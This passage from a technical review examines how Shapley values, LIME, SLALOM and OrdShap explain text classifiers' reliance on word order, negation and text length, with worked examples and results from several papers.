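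The place scores suggest otherwise. Lu and Datta added up the scores over all the words and over all the places, and averaged the sums over the sentence templates where the second sentence does not follow. Positive numbers push the model towards "follows":

| Model | Words | Places | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on identical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 1.01 | −0.60 | 58% | 100% |
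| Trained with swapped pairs | 0.36 | −0.58 | 67% | 64% |
| Trained on bag-of-words failures | 0.37 | −0.69 | 72% | 94% |

Training with swapped pairs reduced the effect of the shared words but barely changed the effect of their positions. On the template with the doctors and lawyers, this model was right every time, yet the positions had the same effect as in the original BERT. The shared words now counted against "follows", apparently because the model had learned to treat them as evidence against it.

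Lu and Datta tested this reading by replacing the second sentence of each pair with a copy of the first. A sentence always follows from itself, but a model that ignores word order gives swapped and identical pairs the same answer, so it cannot get both right. The model trained with swapped pairs was right on 64% of the identical pairs, compared with 94% for the other repaired model.

The scores are weaker evidence than this test. The place total moved only from −0.60 to −0.69 in the better model. On the templates where the second sentence does follow, the place totals were −0.37 for the original BERT, −0.09 for the model trained with swapped pairs and −0.22 for the other model. Lu and Datta take these figures to show that the model trained with swapped pairs is the more sensitive to order on those templates. They suggest overfitting as the cause, as they did for its failure on identical sentences.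 That explanation is a little too convenient because it fits both outcomes, but the accuracy figures don't depend on it.

### Negation and agreement

A sentiment classifier may use the order of the words in "not good" or only their presence. Lu and Datta examined four transformers, each fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They built test sentences like "The movie is not good", and all four classifiers labelled at least 99% of them correctly.

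The positions of both words in "not bad" had high scores in every model. The position scores for "not good" were much lower, and close to zero in BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). This is probably because these models treat "not" as a negative word in itself. It can make "good" less positive from anywhere in the sentence, but it can make "bad" positive only if the model combines the two words in the right way. Ordinary Shapley values would show "not" as important in both phrases.

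If BERT's predictions don't depend on whether "not" comes before "good", a "not" after "good" should also cause errors. Lu and Datta appended phrases such as "not gonna lie" to sentences without negation, producing sentences like "The movie is good not gonna lie". On the positive sentences, the accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT fell from 100% to 85%, while RoBERTa and StructBERT stayed at 100%. StructBERT's training includes putting shuffled words back in order, which may have helped it.

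The drop almost disappeared when the phrase followed a comma (99% for BERT and 96% for DistilBERT) or began the sentence (100% and 99%). The position of "not" therefore affects BERT's predictions, but when "not" is next to the adjective, BERT sometimes classifies the sentence as if the order of the two words didn't matter. Some of these errors may be forgivable, because one of the five appended phrases was "not as expected", and a human reader might also hesitate over a movie that is "good not as expected".

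The remaining experiment tested pretrained language models, not fine-tuned classifiers, on filling in a missing verb, but it shows why comparing absolute and relative scores is useful. In one sentence type, such as "the surgeons that the chef owes ___ short", the model has to choose "are" to agree with "surgeons", although the singular "chef" is closer. In the other, which reverses the order inside the clause ("that owe the chef"), the place of the subject scored clearly higher under absolute position than under relative order. This suggests that the models partly relied on the subject being near the start of the text.

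Lu and Datta put a stray symbol, such as a punctuation mark, in front of each sentence, which moves every word by one position and leaves the grammar intact. On the second sentence type, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 79%, RoBERTa's from 72% to 64% and BERT's from 99% to 94%. On the first type, only DistilBERT's accuracy fell, by five points. The gap between the two scores had correctly predicted where the models would be fragile.

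### The cost of shuffling

Doubling the number of players adds computation to a method that already needs a lot of it. For sequences of only eight symbols, the order-sensitive scores needed about 2,400 runs of the network per sequence, compared with about 330 for ordinary Shapley values. A 100-word review would have 200 players. In most experiments, Lu and Datta reduced the computation by producing one explanation for a whole template, which took about five minutes for each HANS template. A template explanation is fine for auditing a model, but a user who wants to know why the model rejected a particular text needs an explanation of that text.

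A more basic objection is that the shuffled texts aren't language. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025), which concerns classifiers that can decline to answer, uses shuffled film reviews as an example of input far from anything in the training data. If a classifier's output changes on such a text, the cause may be the loss of a particular word order or the fact that the text is gibberish. Lu and Datta deliberately run the model on sentences nobody would write because they want to know how it processes order.

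Their own analysis shows how misleading the result could be. They describe an idealised model that returns a constant whenever any place is missing. Suppose such a model adds up equal contributions from 20 words when they are in order and returns 0 otherwise. A word gets credit only if all 20 places join before it, which happens in 1 of every 21 joining orders. The words therefore share 1/21 of the total and the places get the other 20/21, even though the model uses order only to reject scrambled text.

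In that case, every position has the same score. A classifier that uses the order of two particular words, as in "not bad", should instead have high scores at those two positions. Equal scores everywhere are harder to interpret. They are consistent with a model that rejects gibberish, but the relative scores for the duplicate at the start were also spread evenly, and that network had learned a specific rule.

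The networks in these experiments are also old. The pretrained ones date from 2018 and 2019, and most text classification with large language models now uses prompting without fine-tuning. Later work on order has taken a different direction. *OrdShap* came three years after Lu and Datta's paper, and its developers believed it was the first method to separate a feature's value from its position.

### How much do classifiers use word order?

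In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested how much BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT rely on word order in GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. They took examples that the models had classified correctly and shuffled all the words of one sentence in each. The examples had equal numbers of each label, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Predictions still correct after shuffling |
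|---|---|
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% |
| RTE: does one text follow from the other? | 75.7% |
| QQP: are two questions duplicates? | 83.2% |
| MRPC: are two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% |
| SST-2: is the review positive? | 84.0% |
| QNLI: does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% |

Shuffling the words reduced accuracy to chance only on the grammar task. On the other tasks, the models were almost as confident about the shuffled sentences as about the real ones. A RoBERTa classifier labelled five scrambled versions of "the film 's performances are thrilling" positive, each with a confidence of 1.00.

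Pham and colleagues looked for cues that survive shuffling. In the film reviews, they took the word with the highest LIME score from each sentence whose label stayed the same after every shuffle. The sentence was always positive when a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, and negative 94.4% of the time when the dictionary listed it as negative. They estimate that this one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the examples. In the question-answering task, RoBERTa had 15 attention components that matched words in the question to similar words in the passage, regardless of order. Switching these off cut accuracy on the originally correct examples from 100% to 75.5%, whereas switching off 15 random components lowered it by only about three points.

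They also used LIME to get some information about word order from ordinary word scores. They scored the words in the original sentence and in a shuffled version, then compared the two sets of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the scores have the same proportions. The average similarity was 0.18 for the grammar task and 0.71 for the other five. A large change in the scores suggests that a word's contribution depends on its context. However, the comparison covers only sentences whose label stayed the same after all five shuffles, so it leaves out the cases where order mattered most.

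A model can be made more sensitive to word order, but it loses much of that sensitivity when fine-tuned. Pham and colleagues first trained RoBERTa to recognise sentences in which two words had changed places, and then fine-tuned it on the five tasks. After the first step, its accuracy on shuffled sentences was at chance. After the second, it was right on 64% to 82% of the shuffled examples, which was still less than an ordinary RoBERTa. Average performance on the real tasks improved slightly, by about one point for RTE, and not at all for film reviews. Evidently, training on these tasks does little to encourage sensitivity to word order.

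Large language models behave similarly on some benchmarks and quite differently on others. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, shuffled the words for four open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and the two sizes of OLMo 3, without training them on the tasks. They report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps,

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{shuffled}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

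where $s$ is the model's score and $c$ is the score from guessing. On MNLI, the models kept between 32% and 52%. On ANLI, an inference benchmark whose writers tried to fool strong models, they kept at most 27%, and OLMo 3 was close to chance or below it on two of the three parts. Of the GLUE tasks, the grammar task again suffered most, while film reviews kept most of their performance.

On the same scale, the five robust tasks of 2020 kept between 51% and 79%. This does not show that newer models use order more, because Pham and colleagues shuffled one sentence per example and started from correct predictions, whereas Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled every part of the input. Comparing the same model on MNLI and ANLI is more informative, and suggests that how much order matters depends largely on the benchmark.

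The models might also have recognised scrambled benchmark items from their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign that this explains the robustness. Across five kinds of alteration, items whose source text appeared in OLMo's training data were not consistently more robust than items whose source text did not.

Accuracy alone can be a misleading measure of robustness, because altered text can push a language model towards one answer regardless of content. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer for 87% of MNLI items. By raw accuracy, it appeared to keep 22% of its above-chance performance, but the figure was 49% after a correction for its preferred answer. Shuffling could distort place scores in the same way. These scores are differences in output between shuffled and unshuffled text, so a shift towards one label would look like an effect of word order.

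One way to avoid unfamiliar input is to train a new classifier on shuffled text. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for classifiers that identify which chat model wrote a text. They were right 95.1% of the time with special characters removed, and 88.9% of the time when the words were also shuffled. Word choice therefore provides most of the evidence in these texts. But this test measures what the task requires, and a classifier trained on normal text may still use word order where it doesn't need to.

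A recent test of a small sentiment classifier, based on DistilBERT, again found little reaction to word order. In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) rearranged about 200 short reviews without changing their meaning, as in "This movie I really liked". The classifier correctly kept its label for 96.5% of them. When they inserted a negation, it changed its label for only 28.5%, although a DistilBERT classifier had handled 99% of Lu and Datta's negated sentences. This may be because Lu and Datta's sentences all follow one short pattern, with a plain adjective right after a negation such as "not" or "never that", while a rule that inserts a negation into a real review may not negate the word that carries the sentiment.

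### When the label survives shuffling

A model may rely on word order even if its label stays the same when the words are shuffled. In *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), language models answered questions from given facts almost as well when the words in each fact were randomly shuffled. One possible explanation is that a capable model can restore the original order internally before it answers. Its place scores would then be close to zero even though its reasoning depended on the restored order.

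A model should handle shuffled text more easily when the words leave little doubt about how they fit together. "Bone the dog ate the" has one sensible reading, but shuffling "the doctors visited the lawyers" loses who visited whom. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) reports that language models are more likely to keep their prediction after shuffling when the order carries little information beyond the words themselves. For SST-2, predictions hardly changed however much information the order carried. For RTE, agreement with the original prediction fell to near random when the order carried more information. The average for a task can therefore hide individual texts where order decides the label.

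Language models represent word order internally, even on texts where a classifier might not need it. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how similarly two models represent the same set of sentences. The similarity was 0.47 when both models received the intact sentences. It fell to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases instead, and to 0.22 when it received the original words in scrambled order. Scrambling had little effect in the first layer, but its effect grew towards the middle of the network.

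## What do word scores show when the classifier reacts to length?

Suppose that a classifier returns 1 ("positive") for any text of at least ten words and 0 for anything shorter. We give it a text of twelve different words. Which words they are makes no difference, so the correct explanation is simply that the text is long enough. The standard methods return these scores instead:

| Method | Score of each word |
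|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, with deletion | 0 |
| Shapley values, with deletion | 1/12 |
| LIME, default settings | about 0.15 |
| Any of these, with masking | 0 |

Deleting one word leaves eleven, which doesn't change the output, so the leave-one-out scores are all zero. In the Shapley calculation, a word changes the output only if it is the tenth added, which happens in one of every twelve orders. LIME's sampling and weighting also treat all twelve words alike, and its surrogate fits the altered texts poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.56. Masking words instead of deleting them keeps the text at twelve tokens, so the output never changes.

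None of these scores shows that the classifier is reacting to length. Leave-one-out scores are also erratic. Every word scores 1 in a text of exactly ten words, but 0 in a text of eleven. The Shapley values shrink steadily as the text grows, and in a 200-word review each word's value is 1/200.

Repeated words make the explanation worse. Suppose three of the twelve words are "the", and the method deletes all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does by default. Removing "the" leaves nine words and the output falls to 0, while removing any other word leaves eleven and doesn't change the output. "The" therefore gets a leave-one-out score of 1 and every other word gets 0. A developer would wrongly conclude that the classifier is reacting to the word "the" rather than to length.

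Comparing deletion with masking provides a clue. A classifier that requires at least ten of these twelve particular words would also give each a Shapley value of 1/12 under deletion, but it would give the same values under masking. For the length rule, masking brings the scores down to zero. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a classifier that reacts to position can produce the same disagreement. (The eli5 tutorial has its own demonstration with a classifier that reacts to document length.)

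### Sums and averages

In that example the classifier counts words, but the scores don't show it. Scores can also imply that a classifier counts words when it doesn't. If "good" has a fixed score of 2, an additive explanation predicts 2 for "good", 4 for "good good" and 6 for "good good good". But attention takes a weighted average of the tokens, with weights that sum to 1, so averaging three identical tokens gives the same result as one.

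Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, turn this into an impossibility proof. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a transformer with a single layer. It states that no choice of parameters makes the output equal to

$$b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i)$$

for every text $t_1, \dots, t_n$ up to the maximum length. Here $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the score of token $t_i$ at position $i$. The only exceptions are sums that are constant or depend on the first token alone.

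The proof feeds the network one token repeated $k$ times. Attention works on a value vector computed from each token, and identical tokens have identical value vectors $v$. They also get identical attention weights, which must be $1/k$ each. The result is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{k}\, v = v,$$

whatever $k$ is. Everything after the attention step therefore receives the same input for one copy as for fifty, and the output is the same. The sum, however, must change at some point as copies are added, so the two cannot be equal for all texts.

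Adding layers does not make the vectors depend on $k$. After the first layer, every position holds the same vector, and this vector is the same for every $k$. The second layer therefore also receives identical vectors at every position, and the same argument applies to each later layer. It also applies to causal transformers, where each token averages only over itself and the tokens before it but still gets the same average.

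The proof leaves out position vectors, which let practical models tell the copies apart. Leemann and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the network would have to undo the averaging for a number of texts that grows exponentially with length. This argument is weaker than the proof, because if attention is spread evenly, multiplying the average by the number of tokens undoes the averaging for all texts. The repeated-token texts also lack the special start token that BERT normally places before a text. With that token in the average, the share of attention that goes to the copies can grow with their number, so the model can get some information about length even without position vectors.

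The experiments are more convincing on this point because they use unmodified models. Leemann and colleagues generated texts of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten. They drew the labels from an exactly additive rule in which each "perfect" adds 1.5 to the log odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these texts, then tested them on "perfect" repeated many times. The predicted log odds should have risen by 1.5 with each repetition, but they stayed almost constant, and adding layers did not change this. A plain fully connected network learned the rule approximately.

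In a text that only repeats the word "perfect", each occurrence should have a SHAP score of 1.5, whatever the text's length. For BERT and GPT-2, the score was too high in short texts and too low in long ones. A word's score in a transformer can therefore fall just because the text around it is longer. The test is harsh, because texts made of a single repeated word are nothing like the training data.

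### Two scores per token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that averages as attention does, which they call SLALOM. Each token gets a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and the surrogate predicts the log odds as

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the model's output for that token on its own. Its importance determines its weight in the average when there are other tokens. Suppose "good" has value 2 and importance 1, and "film" has 0 for both. "Good film" then scores 1.46, because "good" gets 73% of the weight. "Good good film" scores 1.69, and a text containing only "good" scores 2 however often the word is repeated.

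In principle, 23 runs of the classifier are enough to find both scores for twelve different tokens, with twelve runs on single tokens and eleven on pairs. This method is numerically unstable, so the software fits the scores to many more samples. One version uses random two-token texts and is fast. The other is designed for fidelity and, like LIME, uses copies of the original text with some tokens removed.

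A word's value and its importance capture different things. For film reviews, the values had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the word weights of a simple bag-of-words classifier, compared with 0.34 for the importances. In one review, "the" had a positive value, but its importance was so low that other words easily outweighed it.

Leemann and colleagues tested fidelity by removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each explanation to predict how the output would change. The high-fidelity version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network. LIME, SHAP and the other additive methods had similar errors, which may be about as low as a sum of word scores can get. Part of SLALOM's advantage may come from fitting this version on texts with a few random tokens removed,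 much like those in the test.

SLALOM still cannot explain the ten-word rule. Repeating a text does not change SLALOM's output, just as it does not change an average of embeddings, so SLALOM cannot distinguish six words from the same six words written twice. It also ignores word order. SLALOM can correct an explanation that counts words when the classifier averages them, but it cannot explain a classifier that does count words.

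### Is the sum good enough around one text?

The impossibility proof covers all texts at once, but an explanation covers only one text and some altered copies of it. A function that is far from additive overall can be nearly additive in a small region, just as a curve looks straight up close.

SLALOM's formula allows a direct check. If the classifier follows the formula exactly, removing a set of tokens $S$ that together hold a share $A$ of the attention changes the output by

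$$F(t) - F(t \setminus S) = \frac{1}{1-A} \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \bigl(v_i - F(t)\bigr).$$

Without the factor $1/(1-A)$, this would be a sum of separate word scores. In a 200-word review with evenly spread attention, removing ten words gives $A = 0.05$, and a simple sum predicts 95% of the true change. If half the words are removed, the sum predicts only half of the change. In "good film", "good" holds 73% of the attention, so the sum predicts only 27% of the change when that word is removed.

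So word scores can be quite accurate for a long text with a few words missing, even though the classifier is not additive. They become unreliable when many words are missing or when one word dominates. LIME removes half the words on average when it alters a text, although it gives more weight to altered texts that are closer to the original.

The results on real models mostly agree. In a test that depends only on how an explanation ranks the tokens, SHAP and the best version of SLALOM tied with an average of 0.032, where lower is better. LIME averaged 0.094, but nearly all of the difference came from GPT-2. On BERT, LIME scored 0.024 and SLALOM 0.023. A developer who only wants to know which words mattered most in one review would gain little from SLALOM's second score. The gap was larger on the fidelity test, which involves the harder task of predicting how much the output changes.

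Leemann and colleagues also reduce their two scores to one, but their derivation contains a slip. The slope of the output $F$ with respect to a token's presence is $\alpha_i (v_i - F)$, but they rank tokens by $v_i e^{s_i}$, which leaves out $F$. The two agree in general only when the output is 0. For "good film", their single score gives "film" a 0, although deleting the word raises the output from 1.46 to 2. "Film" dilutes "good" here, as it did in the classifier that averages embeddings.

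### Length as a cue in real classifiers

The idealised transformer in the proof cannot learn the ten-word rule because it cannot tell nine copies of a word from ten, but real transformers learn such rules easily. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, trained RoBERTa on Yelp reviews after discarding every negative review below a certain length and every positive one above it. The model correctly classified every test review that followed this pattern and misclassified every one that broke it, so it had apparently stopped using the words at all.

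Classes in real data usually overlap in length, so they repeated the experiment with different amounts of overlap:

| Overlap in length between the classes | All test reviews | Length agrees with label | Length contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (original data) | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% | 43% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 19% |
| 0% | 56% | 100% | 0% |

A developer who tests a model on held-out data from the same source would see the accuracy in the third column, which rises as the model gets worse. These are single training runs on artificially filtered data, but the effect is too large to be noise, and three other transformers behaved the same way with no overlap. RoBERTa learned nothing about length when only its embeddings, including the position vectors, were trained, but it did learn about length when only its attention layers were trained.

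Baillargeon and Lamontagne consider the problem rare in public datasets. They encountered it with insurance claims, where files on very costly claims differ in length from files on ordinary ones.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a public collection of Urdu news in which the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. A classifier trained on this collection was 92.9% accurate on its held-out articles. On a second collection, where both classes average about 165 words, it labelled 99.7% of the articles fake, although only half of them were. A classifier trained on the second collection and tested on the first was 77.3% accurate.

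Haroon concludes that the first classifier had learned to treat long articles as fake. This is plausible but not established. When he cut all articles to 50 words before training, accuracy on the first collection fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%. The classifier could still have relied on length, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words and would stand out even after the cut. A classifier trained on English news failed in the same way on a second English collection, although most articles in both collections were so long that the software had cut them to 256 tokens. Something other than length must have caused most of that failure, perhaps the house style of particular publishers.

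Differences in the data do not show what a model has learned from them. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test this by having a language model remove a suspected cue from a text while preserving the meaning, then checking whether the classifier's output changes. When they trained BERT and RoBERTa on the same sentence pairs, BERT relied on some cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not use. Neither sentiment classifier relied on any of the cues the method had found. The equivalent test for length is to make a text longer or shorter without changing what it says.

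Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *One Bias After Another* on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They used school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. A model that scores only correctness should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

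All five reward models failed this test. At normal length, the oldest scored the right answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but it usually did so once the right answer was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored padded answers below wrong ones. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this can overcorrect. Padding does change more than length, though, because it spreads the same content over more words.

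They also identified the bias inside the network by averaging its internal vectors for padded answers and for concise ones, then taking the difference. Removing that component from new inputs shrank the gap between padded and concise answers and preserved accuracy on the concise ones. This kind of explanation can identify length as the cause, which word scores cannot do. If a reward model deducts a fixed amount for each word, the Shapley value under deletion drops by that amount for every word, including those that make the answer correct.

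Language models used as judges also favour long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, controlling for which model wrote each answer and its position in the list. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, or three places better in six-turn conversations.

Longer answers may deserve some of their higher scores, because they often contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content, and that the link flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. The comparison of medical answers cannot separate padding from substance, but the maths test at least holds correctness constant.

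### Explanations of long texts

Length affects the quality of explanations even when it doesn't affect the classifier's output. A surrogate has one weight for each word, so a longer text requires estimating more weights from the same number of samples.

Suppose a method keeps each word with a probability of one half, as Captum's tutorial does, and the surrogate typically misses the classifier's output by 0.3. With 5,000 samples, the random error in each weight is roughly $2 \times 0.3/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.008. If an effect of 1 is spread evenly over 200 words, each word's score should be only 0.005, which is smaller than the error. Doubling the length of the text halves each score, so four times as many samples are needed to distinguish it from noise equally well.

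Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how much LIME's explanations vary. They explained the same predictions with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from the default 5,000, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top-ranked words. They also tried to manipulate the explanations with XAIFooler, a program that replaces less important words with near-synonyms to change LIME's ranking as much as possible while keeping the prediction and the meaning the same. In one description of symptoms, changing "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved "joint" (in "joint pain") from third place to eleventh.

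| Texts | Average length in tokens | Similarity to default explanation | Top words that stay on top, LIME rerun | Top words that stay on top, after XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 230 | 71.5% | 83% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 | 84.0% | 83% | 71% |
| Texts labelled for gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 90% | 73% |

The last two columns are averages over three classifiers. The similarity figures partly support the claim that long texts need more samples. Explanations are clearly least stable for the longest texts, but they are slightly more stable for the 29-token texts than for the 11-token ones, and the three datasets differ in much more than length. On film reviews, small changes in the number of samples noticeably changed the explanations when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples.

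The evidence that long texts are easier to manipulate is weaker. Burger and colleagues argue that a longer document makes the search more efficient because it offers more words to replace, and their program, XAIFooler, did need less time per token on the film reviews. But the share of top words that still ranked at the top after the attack was about the same for all three datasets. Even this comparison is rough, because "top" meant five words for the reviews, three for the symptoms and two for the shortest texts. XAIFooler could also replace up to a tenth of the words in a review, but only about three words in a short text.

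Hospital records are much longer than film reviews. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient with kidney stones had stayed in hospital longer than the median. The summaries ranged from hundreds of tokens to over a thousand, and the model accepted up to 1,024. For 20 summaries, the researchers removed the ten tokens LIME ranked highest, one at a time. The model's confidence usually dropped sharply after the first one or two removals, and it changed little after three or four.

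So a few words can carry most of the effect even in a long text, as they did in these summaries. The problem was that the other words on the list looked informative but had almost no influence. Miok and colleagues also warn, without measuring either effect, that LIME's lists can change from run to run and that averaging over many samples can blur local patterns. They have no short texts for comparison. In their most striking example, 86 of 500 mangled versions of a note still scored above 0.75 for a long stay, but the note was invented and had fewer than 40 words.

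The lists for the real summaries contained many words such as "no" and "and", along with numbers and underscores. Miok and colleagues attribute this to how often such tokens occur and where they appear. Length is another possible reason. Patients who stay longer may well have longer summaries. If a classifier had learned this pattern and LIME deleted all occurrences of a word together, frequent words would get high scores, just as "the" received all the credit in the twelve-word text.

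## Can word scores show that a word mattered because of where it stood?

Suppose a classifier multiplies each word's value by its position in the text and adds up the results, so later words get more weight. "Great" has a value of 3, "good" has a value of 1 and all other words have a value of 0. In "great story good acting", "great" contributes 3 × 1 and "good" contributes 1 × 3. Each scores 3, and the output is 6.

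Leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and LIME all give these same numbers if they mask the removed words. The scores also predict the output for every masked version of the text, so they would pass a fidelity test. But they don't show that "great" is the stronger word in the weaker position. In "good story great acting", "good" scores 1 and "great" scores 9. The score for one occurrence of a word combines the effect of the word itself with the effect of its position, and a reader cannot separate the two.

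A score for each distinct word loses even more information. In "good story good acting", the first "good" contributes 1 and the second contributes 3. By default, LIME gives both occurrences a single weight, which hides this difference. If a word counts for a label in the first sentence and equally against it in the last, its weight could be near zero.

If a method scores each occurrence of a word separately and the scores differ, the word's position may be the reason. But the occurrences also have different neighbours, which could explain the difference just as well, and many words occur only once, so there is no second score to compare.

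### A score for every word in every place

The method in *OrdShap* moves each word through every place in the text. It puts word $i$ in place $\ell$, shuffles the other words among the remaining places, and computes the Shapley value of word $i$ in that arrangement by masking. The average over all the shuffles is

$$\gamma_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{(n-1)!}\sum_{\sigma:\ i\text{ in place }\ell} \phi_i(\sigma),$$

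where $n$ is the number of words and $\phi_i(\sigma)$ is the ordinary Shapley value of word $i$ when the text has the order $\sigma$. The result is a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each place.

The average of each row is the word's value score. The slope of the best-fitting straight line through the row is the word's position score, which is positive if the word contributes more when it comes later. In the example above, the row for "great" is 3, 6, 9, 12, which has an average of 7.5 and a slope of 3. The row for "good" is 1, 2, 3, 4, which has an average of 2.5 and a slope of 1. The scores now distinguish the two words, and the value scores have the correct ratio of three to one.

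### Hats, a bag and gloves

The OrdShap paper illustrates the method with items drawn from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. A pair of gloves is worth 2 after a bag. Single gloves and the bag are worth nothing. The sequence to explain is hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove, which is worth 0 because all the hats come before the bag and the gloves don't make a pair.

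Ordinary Shapley values are zero for all six items. Removing items never puts a hat after the bag, so every subset is worth nothing. OrdShap gives these scores, which follow from the payoffs:

| Item | Place 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
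| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a hat is fixed in place $\ell$, the bag is equally likely to be in any of the other five places, so it comes before the hat with probability $(\ell-1)/5$. In the Shapley calculation the bag also has to join before the hat, which happens half the time, so the hat's score is $3 \times \tfrac12 \times (\ell-1)/5 = 0.3(\ell-1)$. When the bag is fixed in place $\ell$ instead, it gains 3 for each hat that has already joined and stands after it. With three hats, the bag's score is $3 \times 3 \times \tfrac12 \times (6-\ell)/5 = 0.9(6-\ell)$.

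The paper's commentary contradicts itself. It correctly describes the hats as more valuable in later places, but then gives "Hat" a strongly negative position score and interprets this as a loss of value in later places. Based on the payoffs, the hat's slope is positive, and the strongly negative slope is the bag's.

### The scores ignore the original order

The averages for the six items add up to 4.5, although the sequence is worth 0. OrdShap's value scores sum to the average payoff over all possible orders, and the order the user wanted to explain has no special role. If the bag came first and the three hats followed, the sequence would be worth 9, but every average and slope in the table would stay the same.

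The original order only determines which cell of each row to look at. The hats are in places 1, 2 and 3 and the bag is in place 4, so their cells are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8. These add up to 2.7, which is still not 0, because each cell is calculated with all the other items shuffled. OrdShap can therefore show how a classifier treats a set of words in different places, but it does not divide up the output for one text.

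OrdShap separates classifiers A and B from the earlier sections, as order-sensitive Shapley values do. A requires "a" before "b", and B requires both words in any order. For B, each word scores 1/2 in either position, so the value scores are 1/2 and the slopes are zero. For A, "a" scores 1/2 in first place and 0 in second, and "b" does the reverse. Both value scores are therefore 1/4, and the slopes are −1/2 for "a" and +1/2 for "b". But the OrdShap scores for A are the same for "a b", where A returns 1, and "b a", where it returns 0.

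OrdShap also cannot always distinguish order from position. For example, a classifier E could add half a point each for "a" in first place and "b" in second place. E scores each word independently of the other, yet its matrix is identical to A's. An interaction score would distinguish the two classifiers, because only A's output depends on the two words in combination. One of Lu and Datta's two shuffling variants, which moves words as a group, addresses the same difference in longer texts.

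The slope also loses information. If a classifier reacts to "bad" only in the first or last position of a ten-word text, the row for "bad" is 1, then eight zeros, then 1. The full row shows this pattern, but its slope is zero, the same as for a word whose position makes no difference.

### The link to game theory

In 1997, Sanchez and Bergantiños extended the Shapley value to games in which the payoff depends on the order of the players. Their value for player $i$ is

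$$\phi_i^{\text{SB}} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}}\ \sum_{\pi} \frac{(n-|S|-1)!}{n!\,(|S|+1)} \sum_{k=1}^{|S|+1}\bigl[\omega(\pi_{+i,k}) - \omega(\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all line-ups of the players in $S$, $\omega$ is the payoff of a line-up, and $\pi_{+i,k}$ is the line-up with player $i$ inserted in slot $k$. The formula averages the changes in payoff over every slot. For "a" in classifier A, the payoff changes only when "a" is added to "b". One of the two slots raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and the result is 1/4, the same as the value score above.

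This formula alone could not fill the matrix. If only two words are present, a third can be inserted in only three places, so the formula can't score it at place 50 of a long review. OrdShap therefore rearranges the whole text first and then masks the absent words, so that each remaining word has a definite place among all $n$.

*OrdShap* proves that the row averages are Sanchez-Bergantiños values for a suitably averaged game. They are the only scores that meet four conditions: the scores add up to the average payoff over all orders, interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each game. The slope does not have these guarantees and is only a convenient summary.

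A corollary shows that the value score equals the ordinary Shapley value of a classifier whose output is averaged over all orders of the words present. A developer who wanted only the value scores could therefore run standard SHAP software on a function that shuffles the input several times and averages the classifier's outputs.

### Cost and approximations

An exact calculation combines every subset of the words with every ordering of the text. For ten words, that is 1,024 × 3,628,800, or about 3.7 billion combinations. The developers offer two approximations.

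For each word, the first draws random arrangements of the text and random groups of words already included, and records how much the output changes when the word is added. It assigns each change to the word's position in that arrangement, which gives an estimate of the whole matrix.

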